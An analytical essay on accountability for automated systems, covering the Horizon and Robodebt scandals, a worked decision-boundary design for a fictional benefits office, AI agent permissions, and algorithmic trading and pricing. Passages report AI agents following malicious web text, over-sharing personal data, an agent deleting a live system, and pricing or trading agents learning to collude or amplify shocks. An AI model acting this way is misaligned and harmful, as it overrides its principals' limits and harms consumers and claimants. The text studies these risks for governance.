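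Fujitsu knew of bugs in Horizon, the accounting system it supplied to the Post Office, that affected branch accounts. In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had failed to tell the courts about them. The Post Office disclosed that advice to convicted postmasters only in 2020. By then 555 postmasters had sued the Post Office, and the High Court had found in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

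The presumption that computers are reliable remained law after the Horizon scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how to change it for criminal cases, and it was still in force when the consultation closed in April. One difficulty is that a duty to prove every computer reliable would cover text messages and shop till receipts as well as systems like Horizon. A narrower rule could require an organisation to disclose known faults and error rates whenever its own software is the main evidence against somebody. The same rule would suit a benefits tribunal, where the woman with the corrected payroll entry can't inspect the matching software either.

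### Forums that could not see, or did not act

In both scandals, people were already accountable on paper. Australia had department heads who answered to ministers and ministers who answered to parliament. The Post Office had a board and a government shareholder, and its prosecutions went before a judge. The convicted postmasters were held to account more severely than anyone else in either case.

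Some of the bodies that institutions answered to lacked information. The criminal courts never saw Fujitsu's error records, and Australia's Cabinet did not see the legal advice on Robodebt's income averaging. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the royal commission found that officials had misled his office.

Others had the information but lacked the power or will to act on it. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept sending notices to everyone else. It did not challenge the rulings in a higher division, where hearings and decisions were public. Naming a senior person would not have changed this by itself, because Campbell's position was already clear and no forum acted on it until years later.

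Lawsuits by the people harmed did more in both countries. The postmasters' claim forced the disclosure of Fujitsu's records. In Australia, Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the government would have had to defend averaging in public. After getting advice from its most senior lawyer, the Solicitor-General, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. Few claimants have the lawyers and time that Amato and the postmasters had. An agency could get the same warning earlier if it published every lost appeal and its named head had to tell an outside auditor, within a fixed time, whether the fault behind each loss had affected anyone else.

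## How a decision boundary is written for a deployed system

An agency head can promptly tell an outside auditor about a fault only if she knows which decisions are hers, what evidence should worry her and who can switch the system off. The agency should settle these points before launch, because after a scandal everyone involved has a reason to dispute what was agreed. The benefits office could fit its decision boundary on one page, though it would have to do some counting first. The office and its figures are fictional.

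### Listing and sorting the decisions

The office should list decisions rather than systems. "Payroll matching" sounds like one decision but contributes to several: whether two records belong to the same person, whether the office overpaid that person, whether to demand the money back, whether to deduct it from their benefit, and whether to refer them for fraud investigation.

The list should also include decisions that staff used to make without written rules. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that front-line staff use their discretion where managers' rules don't cover a case, and that an organisation loses this when software replaces them. A caseworker might have held back a letter to a man whose wife had died that week, but the software will send it unless somebody has designed it to account for bereavement.

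The office can then sort the decisions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the office could undo it, and whether the claimant could realistically contest it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses some of the same factors in its guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the guidance's launch in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates factors that make an error worse, such as an agent being able to change records rather than only read them, from factors that make an error more likely, such as a complicated task.

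It is easy to misjudge whether an action is reversible. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending a communication, deleting data and making a payment. The office can cancel a false demand for £150, but the claimant may already have borrowed the money to pay it.

One of IMDA's case studies shows why the office also needs to ask about contesting a decision. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could feasibly review it. Its agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates. Dayos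 could manage without a question about contesting because an employee knows at once when a password reset has failed, whereas a claimant who receives a false demand may believe it.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the office undo it? | Can the claimant contest it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand under £200, records agree | Usually small | Mostly, with a refund | Yes, if she has her payslips | System |
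| Demand of £200 or more, or claimant in hardship | Serious | Partly | With difficulty | Caseworker |
| Demand based on a corrected or conflicting record | Varies, but an error is likely | Partly | Hardly, because the employer holds the evidence | Nobody, until the employer has confirmed the wages |
| Deduction from benefit, or fraud referral | Very serious | Often not | Only after the damage | Specialist caseworker; the system may not start either |

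### Counting what people can check

The office has so far reckoned on 960 proper checks a day, which assumes that all twenty caseworkers do nothing else for eight hours. In fact eight of them answer calls, hear disputes and decide on deductions. The other twelve have about six productive hours each after meetings and breaks. A new screen shows the claim beside the payroll history, which cuts a check from ten minutes to six:

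Checks a day = 12 reviewers × 360 minutes ÷ 6 minutes = 720

The reviewers can therefore understand 720 of the 6,000 notices the system proposes each day, or 12 per cent. The office uses 300 of those checks for a random audit of notices that nobody would otherwise read. The other 420 go to the most serious and least certain cases: demands of £200 or more, claimants in hardship, and cases where the employer's answer leaves the wages unclear.

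An earlier version of the boundary sent every corrected or conflicting record to a caseworker. There are 900 such records a day, so the reviewers would have gone back to signing without reading. In the new version, the system writes to the employer instead of the claimant. If the employer does not answer within 14 days, the match lapses, whereas under Robodebt a missing answer led to a debt.

This leaves 4,680 notices a day that the system may send by itself, and the head of debt recovery answers for them as a group. Most of the old false demands came from corrected entries, so the office expects about 1 per cent of the automatic notices to be wrong. The audit should stop about three of these errors a day, and roughly 44 false demands will still go out. Anyone who thinks a person must decide every case will object to that number, but under the boundary someone at least has to know it and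 defend it.

### What an audit of 300 can show

If a share p of the notices is wrong and the auditors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, the chance that every notice in the sample is correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The audit therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error if the auditors recognise every error they see, and about a 78 per cent chance if they recognise only half.

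One error in 300 notices is a poor measure of how many notices are wrong. It suggests a rate of 0.3 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.8 per cent, or 86 false demands a day. Even three errors, the expected number, are compatible with rates from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The office gets a better estimate by adding up its daily results. After twenty working days it will have checked 6,000 notices, and if 60 were wrong, the rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.3 per cent.

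This affects when the system should stop. If the head of debt recovery halted it after any error in the audit, she would halt it on 19 days out of 20, and somebody would soon switch off the alarm. She could instead set the limit at eight errors in a day's sample. At an error rate of 1 per cent, chance alone would trigger a halt about once in four months. If the rate jumped to 3 per cent, there would be roughly a two-thirds chance of a halt on the first day and a 90 per cent chance within two days.

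### If the volume doubles

Suppose the office starts checking a second benefit and the system proposes 12,000 notices a day. Reviewers can then understand only 6 per cent of them. The audit can stay at 300 notices, because its precision depends far more on the size of the sample than on the share of notices it covers. But at the same 1 per cent error rate, the system would produce about 94 false automatic notices a day, of which the audit would remove three.

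The serious cases are a bigger problem because they rise from 420 to 840 a day. With the audit, the office needs 1,140 checks a day but can do only 720, so the queue would grow by 420 every day. If the reviewers tried to keep up, they would have less than four minutes a case. The office could hire seven more reviewers, raise the £200 threshold and let the system send larger demands alone, or limit how many matches the system runs.

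The new screen supports Romanchuk and Bondar's view that better tools only postpone this problem, since doubling the volume more than cancels the time the screen saved. The boundary should therefore specify in advance what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can check. The safest default for claimants is to hold the surplus cases unsent. This loses some public money, and a minister who finds that loss unacceptable can fund the seven reviewers.

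### Stops and owners

IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default if the approval process fails, for example because nobody can reach the supervisor or no policy covers the action. In the benefits office, an unapproved demand should stay in the queue however long the caseworker is off sick.

The office also has to design a way to stop the system. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium suggested predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk systems, but some members warned that a kill switch might also block payments across the financial system. The benefits office has the same problem if its matching system shares software with the one that pays benefits. The head of debt recovery needs a switch that stops debt demands but leaves benefit payments running, and she should test it before she needs it.

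Each class of decision then needs one owner with both authority and capacity. IMDA's example from the accountancy firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among a use case owner, a technology risk team, the developers and the experts who approve the text. This division is reasonable, and it names one person who answers for the use as a whole. In the benefits office, the head of debt recovery can stop the automatic notices without asking anyone. That authority is of little use unless she also has an analyst, the daily audit results and notice of every change the supplier makes.

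The auditors should not depend on her. Caetano and colleagues describe the usual corporate arrangement, in which the business manages its own risks, a separate compliance team advises and checks, and internal audit reports directly to the board. The office could let the reviewers do the daily checks while internal audit draws the sample and decides some of the same cases again.

### What the office can hand to someone else

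An agency rarely runs every part of a system itself. It can decide which parts to buy as separate components by using two variables from Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, verification cost and responsibility transferability. Verification cost is the cost of establishing that an output is correct, complete and good enough to defend. Responsibility is transferable if it can pass to another party through a contract, a professional rule or an insurance policy. If verification cost is low and responsibility is transferable, the agency can buy the component. Otherwise, it should keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off.

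An office can easily buy a system that reads figures from scanned payslips, because a clerk can compare the figures with the scan and the supplier can guarantee the system's accuracy. Buying a system that translates notices into Somali is harder because nobody in the office can check the result, but a certified translator could vouch for it. Hydari and Muzaffar accept this route, since certification or a warranty makes checking easier for the customer. But the office remains responsible for deciding that a claimant owes money, however good the match behind the demand, just as a lawyer remains responsible for a brief even if a supplier has verified every citation.

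A warranty can make a supplier pay for a mistake, but a tribunal hearing the claimant's case will still expect the office to explain the decision. The office should therefore treat responsibility as transferable only if the other party will also supply the explanation.

These classifications can change. Hydari and Muzaffar expect tasks to become easier to hand over as testing improves and as regulators and insurers adapt, but they expect work to be handed back after failures. They also expect customers to demand control of the evidence and sign-off before giving up the external tool.

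### How much an agent may do before it asks

Suppose the office adds an AI agent that investigates payroll mismatches. It can read files, write to employers and draft notices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, here the caseworker.

| Level | User's role | How the agent would handle a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
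| 1 | Operator | The caseworker investigates, and the agent finds or summarises documents when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and she can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the investigation and asks for her knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent finishes the case and asks her only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes every case, and she can only monitor it |

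Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for the user. They also separate autonomy from what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little power to cause harm. A decision boundary for an agent therefore has to specify both what the agent can access and when it must ask the user.

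*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces the idea of such a scale to an older, ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It holds that higher levels need stricter controls, which is a sensible rule of thumb, but a lower level is not always safer. If the benefits office made the agent ask before every step of 6,000 cases a day, caseworkers would approve the steps without reading them. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and recommends asking for approval only at significant points.

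The office can use different levels for different decisions. The agent might work at level 4 on small demands and level 2 on large ones, with no access to the system that makes deductions. But the scale leaves out the claimant, because she is not the user. An agent could consult a caseworker at every turn and still never give the claimant a chance to explain.

### Permissions and instructions

To stop the agent from sending a demand of £200 or more by itself, the office could write the limit in the agent's instructions or make the mailing service reject any such demand that lacks a caseworker's approval code. IMDA prefers the second kind of limit, especially for higher-risk actions, because an agent may forget an instruction or an attacker may bypass it.

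Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, including one that helped citizens apply for social assistance. The agent was supposed to leave out personal details that the application did not need, but it included them in a significant number of cases. Its logs showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had. In another test, malicious text sometimes led an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted sites would block those visits regardless of what the agent had read.

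The irrelevant details are harder to deal with, because no fixed list can cover what every application needs. IMDA accepts that safeguards that use a model's judgement can work better for risks like these. Another solution is to keep the information away from the agent. According to IMDA's case study, the data company Terminal 3 has a payroll agent that receives reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details, which stay inside secure hardware. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much money it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This is Terminal 3's own account, with no independent test. The benefits office could still apply the principle cheaply by removing medical notes from the files the agent reads.

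Permissions help only if somebody has set them properly. Amazon's coding agent Kiro could delete a live system because people had given it permission to. IMDA suggests giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named person or department, and never letting users grant an agent more rights than they have themselves. A caseworker's agent could then open only the files she could open.

### Rules that drift into prompts

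Written instructions cause a second problem even when the agent follows them. In March, a team leader adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to close any dispute in which the claimant has not attached a payslip. The queue shrinks, everyone is pleased, and in June the team leader moves to another job. The added line has changed who must prove a debt, which is a legal policy, but the people in charge of legal policy don't know about the change.

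Hydari and Muzaffar call the result rule debt, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take a shortcut. Rule debt builds up when an agent applies a rule outside the organisation's governed systems, the organisation still answers for the outcome, and neither the supplier nor the company running the agent maintains the rule.

Under IMDA's advice on changes, the March edit could pass with only a light review. IMDA suggests lighter review for minor changes "such as prompt refinements" and full review for material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. The team leader's sentence looks like a refinement, but it would do more harm to claimants than many model updates. The office should sort changes by the decision they affect. A new greeting can go in at once, but anything that changes who receives a demand, how much it is for or what evidence counts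 needs the owner's approval and a test on old cases, even if it is one line long.

### The boundary record

The office also has to decide what to log. Agents can take different steps to reach an answer, even from the same input, so Hydari and Muzaffar want the record to show the steps and tools as well as the result. IMDA says nobody should be able to delete the logs of failures. It also warns that agents produce more logs than people can easily use, and advises organisations to concentrate on high-risk actions. For human approvals, the office should log which documents the caseworker opened as well as her signature.

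IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take. The office may have questions after seeing those figures, but it would still have to plant errors to learn what its reviewers miss.

Filled in with the fictional office's figures, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find overpaid benefit and ask for it back |
| Volume | Up to 6,000 proposed notices a day |
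| System may do alone | Send a demand if the records agree, the claimant's demands over 12 months total less than £200 and her file shows no hardship (about 4,680 a day) |
| Needs a caseworker's approval | Larger demands, claimants in hardship and doubtful replies from employers (up to 420 a day; the rest wait unsent) |
| System must refuse | Demands based on corrected or conflicting records (about 900 a day; it asks the employer instead); all deductions and fraud referrals |
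| Escalate the same day | A claimant mentions eviction, serious illness or a death; a caseworker calls her |
| Stop all demands | Eight or more errors in a day's audit, or an unannounced change by the supplier; benefit payments continue |
| Owners | Head of debt recovery for automatic notices and letters to employers; the approving caseworker for each demand she approves; head of the hardship team for deductions |
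| What the owners have | Head: power to stop the system, an analyst and daily audit results. Caseworkers: six minutes a case, the full payroll history and power to cancel |
| Claimant's remedy | A telephone number on every notice; recovery pauses until a person has decided the dispute |
| Checks | Random audit of 300 automatic notices a day; planted errors every quarter |
| Record kept | Data used, version of each rule and prompt, agent's steps, documents opened, decision and reasons |
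| Answers to | Internal audit every month; the national audit office every year |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, unless the agency head renews it |
| Reopens early | Volume 10 per cent above the limit, a new model or matching rule, a change in the law, or a successful appeal that reveals a shared fault |

### How boundaries fail

People find ways around a boundary that slows them down. A caseworker with a long queue might split a £380 debt into two demands of £190 so that the system sends both without approval, so the record counts each claimant's demands over 12 months. The office could also look for a sudden rise in demands just below £200. Other workarounds don't appear in the office's data, such as when somebody pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot on her own phone because the approved agent takes too long.

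Making the approved route easier helps with this. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds government digital services, found that its first rules for coding agents created a lot of work for the people approving actions. It then let developers use a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where agents could run some commands without constant approval, and simplified the approved way of connecting agents to other tools. These changes seem reasonable for software development, where a sandbox can contain a mistake. A benefits office can't contain a mistake in a letter that has already reached someone's home, so it would do better to remove pointless approvals and keep the few that protect claimants.

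Categories also go out of date. As wages rise and the £200 threshold stays the same, more ordinary cases need approval. If an employer changes its payroll software and corrections no longer carry the mark the system checks for, the 900 cases that should go back to employers end up among the automatic notices, even though every rule in the record still appears to be in force.

The owner's understanding can decay in the same way. The head of debt recovery may have understood the matching rule well in her first year and not looked at it since. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion in which 22 software practitioners and academics worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people accept an AI system's decisions without thinking them through. One discussion can't show how common this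 is.

An expiry date forces somebody to review the boundary, but stopping 4,680 notices a day would be expensive, so the agency head will be tempted to renew it without much thought. Before each renewal, the office could ask a caseworker who joined since the previous one to sort 50 recent files into the classes without seeing the system's answers. If she and the system disagree about many of the files, either the classes no longer fit the cases or nobody has explained the classes to her.

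## Accountability when automated systems move markets

When a benefits office sends a false demand, it can find the notice and the person responsible for it. A harmful price can be harder to trace because it may come from thousands of orders or quotes that all looked normal. Who can answer for it depends on whether one firm's system failed, rival firms' systems pushed prices up without any agreement, or many systems that worked properly all did the same thing at once.

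### Knight Capital and the limits on orders

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg had relied on another part of the system to stop it once it had traded enough shares. Knight moved that part in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so on the morning of the launch the eighth server kept sending orders without counting the ones already filled. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated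 Power Peg on those as well.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for failures that went well beyond the technician's mistake. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check an installation. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had no software to stop trading when the account passed it.

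This was the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule, which brokers have had to follow since 2011. The rule applies to any broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives its customers access to one. The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed limits the broker has set in advance or whose price or size looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot blame a customer's trading program. Each year, the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

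The limits set a decision boundary for the system, which may send any order within them and must refuse the rest. The chief executive signs for the arrangement as a whole, but the value of that signature depends on what the certificate says. The SEC found that Knight's certificate for 2012 did not state that the controls complied with the rule, and it charged the firm but no individual.

A firm can also comply with the rule in form only, by setting limits so high that they never stop an order. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for this. Merrill's system would have accepted a single order for 5 million shares of a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

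EU rules that took effect in 2018 cover more of the work that comes before an order:

| | US Market Access Rule | EU rules on algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The broker that sends orders to the exchange | The firm that runs the algorithm, any firm that gives it access to the market, and the trading venue |
| Before launch | No set test for each algorithm | Testing, then approval by a person whom senior management has chosen |
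| During trading | Automatic rejection of orders outside the limits | Automatic limits, real-time monitoring and a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders |
| Every year | A review and the chief executive's certificate | A self-assessment and a validation report that senior management approves |

Under the EU rules, someone would have had to approve Knight's new software and might have caught the error before the market opened, but an approver who trusted the technician could also have missed the eighth server. The American rule has the advantage of requiring one person's signature. The EU's term "senior management" can mean several people, and each can believe that another one read the report.

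Britain kept the EU's rules when it left, and a case from London shows an automatic block working where a warning failed. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it outright. For the rest, they displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode it. An algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of European shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

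Nobody could apply the case-by-case view here. Knight's trades came at almost 1,500 a second, and Citigroup's trader had the power to stop the order, but the screen made it easy to let it through. The institutional view works much better because a firm can set limits, test them and switch its system off. Knight also lost its own money, nearly 40 times the amount of the fine, which gives other brokers a good reason to check their servers. The benefits office has no such reason, since its claimants bear the losses from its mistakes.

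Knight had built its own software, so considering the developer separately adds little here. If Knight had bought the software, it would still have been accountable for the orders under the Market Access Rule, and it could have pursued the supplier afterwards.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

A limit on orders does not protect customers from prices that are too high. Price-fixing law usually depends on an agreement between competitors, but programs that learn from experience may keep prices high without one.

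Suppose two petrol stations in a town each let such a program set their prices. The owners never speak to each other, and nobody has told the programs to cooperate. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated this kind of market with a simple method called Q-learning. It works as follows:

1. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is just the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round.
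2. The program usually picks the price with the highest score. Sometimes it tries another price at random, but it does this less and less as the rounds go by.
3. After each round it looks at its profit and updates the score of the price it charged.

The update follows this formula:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Q(s, p) is the score of price p in situation s, π is the profit from the round, and α sets how quickly the program revises its scores. The last term is the best score available in the new situation, s′. The program multiplies that score by δ, a number below 1, so that later profit counts for less than profit today.

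The last term allows high prices to survive. If the other seller tends to respond to a price cut with one of its own, a cut leads to a situation with poor scores, which lowers the score for cutting. Say both stations charge a high price and earn £185 a day each. One cuts its price and earns £230 on the first day. The other then cuts its price too, and the first station earns £100, £130 and £160 on the next three days before both return to the old price. The cut gains the first station £45 and then loses it £165, so after enough trials its program learns to keep the price high.

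Calvano and colleagues tested for this. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised prices to near the old level. Programs that had merely failed to learn how to compete would not have behaved like that.

They measured the result as a share of the possible gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

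Δ is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture. If each station would earn £100 a day under competition and £200 under a joint monopoly, a profit of £185 gives a Δ of 85 per cent. With two sellers, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent. It fell with more sellers but was still 56 per cent with four.

The usual objection is that this takes too long. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face real rivals it had never practised against.

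Language models weaken the objection because they don't have to start from nothing. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked pairs of pricing agents built on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected these prices. When reminded that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive level. GPT-4 is old by now, so the experiment is better evidence that language models can keep prices high without being told to cooperate than of how far current models would go.

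Trading programs can learn to avoid competing with each other. Traders who know something about a share's value make more money if they all trade on it gently, because aggressive trading reveals the information and moves the price. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simulated programs learned this restraint in two ways. Some responded to an unusual price by trading aggressively for a while. Others gave up aggressive trading too early, after a few unlucky results, and never tried it again. Both kinds of restraint hurt other investors, but regulators looking for retaliation between programs would find none in the second.

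Evidence from real markets is more limited. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but not at stations with no local competitor. Where there were only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. These results fit Calvano's simulations, but the researchers had to infer who had adopted the software from changes in pricing behaviour, and they could not examine how it worked.

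### RealPage and the question of agreement

The largest American dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases and received recommendations based on one another's data. The landlords may never have discussed rents, but they had all signed up to the same service and knew roughly how it worked.

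RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop its software from using competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, to train its models on such data only once it was at least 12 months old, and to accept a monitor. By then, landlords and other defendants had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

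Two state laws from October 2025 spread responsibility between the supplier and its customers:

- New York's covers companies that operate or license software to coordinate rents. It also covers landlords who set rents by its recommendations, if they do so knowingly or recklessly.
- California's AB 325 applies to any industry. It covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. Nobody may use or supply it as part of an illegal agreement, or coerce another business into adopting its prices. The law also makes it easier for a claim to survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

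The RealPage case supports the view that the developer must answer for an automated system. RealPage collected the data, designed the recommendations, and could change them for every landlord at once. Requiring a letting agent to approve each rent would have given no protection, because the agent could not tell from a rent of $2,000 whether it was the result of competition.

The two petrol stations would probably fall outside both laws. Their owners use separate programs, share no private data, and have not made an agreement or coerced anyone. Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap fits them better than it fits the benefits office, since nobody chose the high price and no engineer wrote a rule that produces it. But each owner chose a program that maximises long-run profit, and could have found out what it does by running the same test as Calvano and colleagues.

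The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that the law should ban pricing programs that behave this way, and that investigators should identify them by feeding programs simulated prices. The law could then require a named manager at each company to run the test before launch and keep the result. Relying on her to do so voluntarily would be a mistake because, unlike Knight's shareholders, who wanted its system fixed, the owner of a petrol station whose margins have risen has little reason to ask why.

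### When every system does its job

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares, which had already fallen that day, lost about 600 more points in five minutes and regained most of them within 20 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later traced the start of this "flash crash" to a fund manager trying to protect itself against falling prices. It used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of a share index.

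The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That usually keeps a large seller from swamping the market. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if high-speed traders buy those 900 and quickly pass them back and forth, raising the next minute's volume to 20,000, the program then sells 1,800, although no new buyers have arrived. In one 14-second period that afternoon, high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

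An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Most of those involved had a reasonable defence. The fund was hedging, the high-speed traders were limiting their risk, and other firms had switched off their programs because prices looked wrong, as a careful firm should. The cause is also disputed. The Chicago exchange denied that the fund's order caused the crash. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, but researchers disagree about how much he contributed to it.

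Markets still behave like this without any AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) reports that funds that use borrowed money and promise a multiple of the market's daily return amplified recent falls in South Korean shares. A fund that promises double the return might hold £200 of shares for every £100 its investors put in. If shares fall by 10 per cent, it has £180 of shares and £80 of investors' money, so it must sell £20 of shares to get back to double. Every fund of this kind sells when prices fall, as its prospectus says it will.

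AI agents could make such episodes faster and harder to foresee. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46 per cent of full respondents to the Bank and FCA's October survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The committee thinks harm could occur even if each agent pursues its intended objective.

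Some agents might also learn to make a crisis worse. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned in 2024 that neural networks could learn "the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). A program that has bet on falling prices could learn that its own selling pushes them down further. Hall said heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. That rule is sensible for one firm's program, but a head of trading can't see what competitors' agents are about to do.

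### A boundary for the whole market

Breeden doubted that firms could realistically have a person approve everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. She asked whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She raised the option of a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

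Exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, and they close for the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. Nobody has to work out who caused the fall, or whether software was involved, before trading stops.

Circuit breakers can go wrong. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, and the authorities suspended it. A breaker aimed at AI would also need a way to identify orders from AI agents. The EU's record-keeping rules help a little, because firms must identify the algorithm behind an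 order, but the market may have recovered or collapsed by the time a regulator has read the records.

The Bank is studying this risk in advance through Project Logos, in which it works with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets where AI agents manage portfolios. Breeden wants to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether developers could build public policy aims into its objectives. If one feature proved to be a major cause of herding, regulators could ask developers to change it, which would be easier than asking every fund to behave differently from the others.

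Hall was more relaxed about the need for new rules in *Principals and Agents*, a talk of 11 November 2026 in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He described a "new age of delegation" but said that delegation is not new, and nor is the danger that an agent's aims will differ from its principal's. He emphasised governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulation. Banks have long dealt with traders whose bonuses reward them for taking too much risk, and many of the remedies, such as position limits and supervisors who can stop a trade, would also work on software.

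This deals well with a firm that loses control of its agent, but in the flash crash most programs did roughly what their owners wanted, so perfect obedience would not have prevented it. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall also warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Breeden has the better argument on this point, because existing duties fall mainly on individual firms, and no firm can control the combined effect of all their trading.

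International guidance on adopting AI has the same limitation, because a fund could follow all 12 practices proposed by the Financial Stability Board and still sell at the same moment as everyone else. The board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, consulted on the practices in June 2026. They include management oversight, testing and incident handling. The board also described agents as a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

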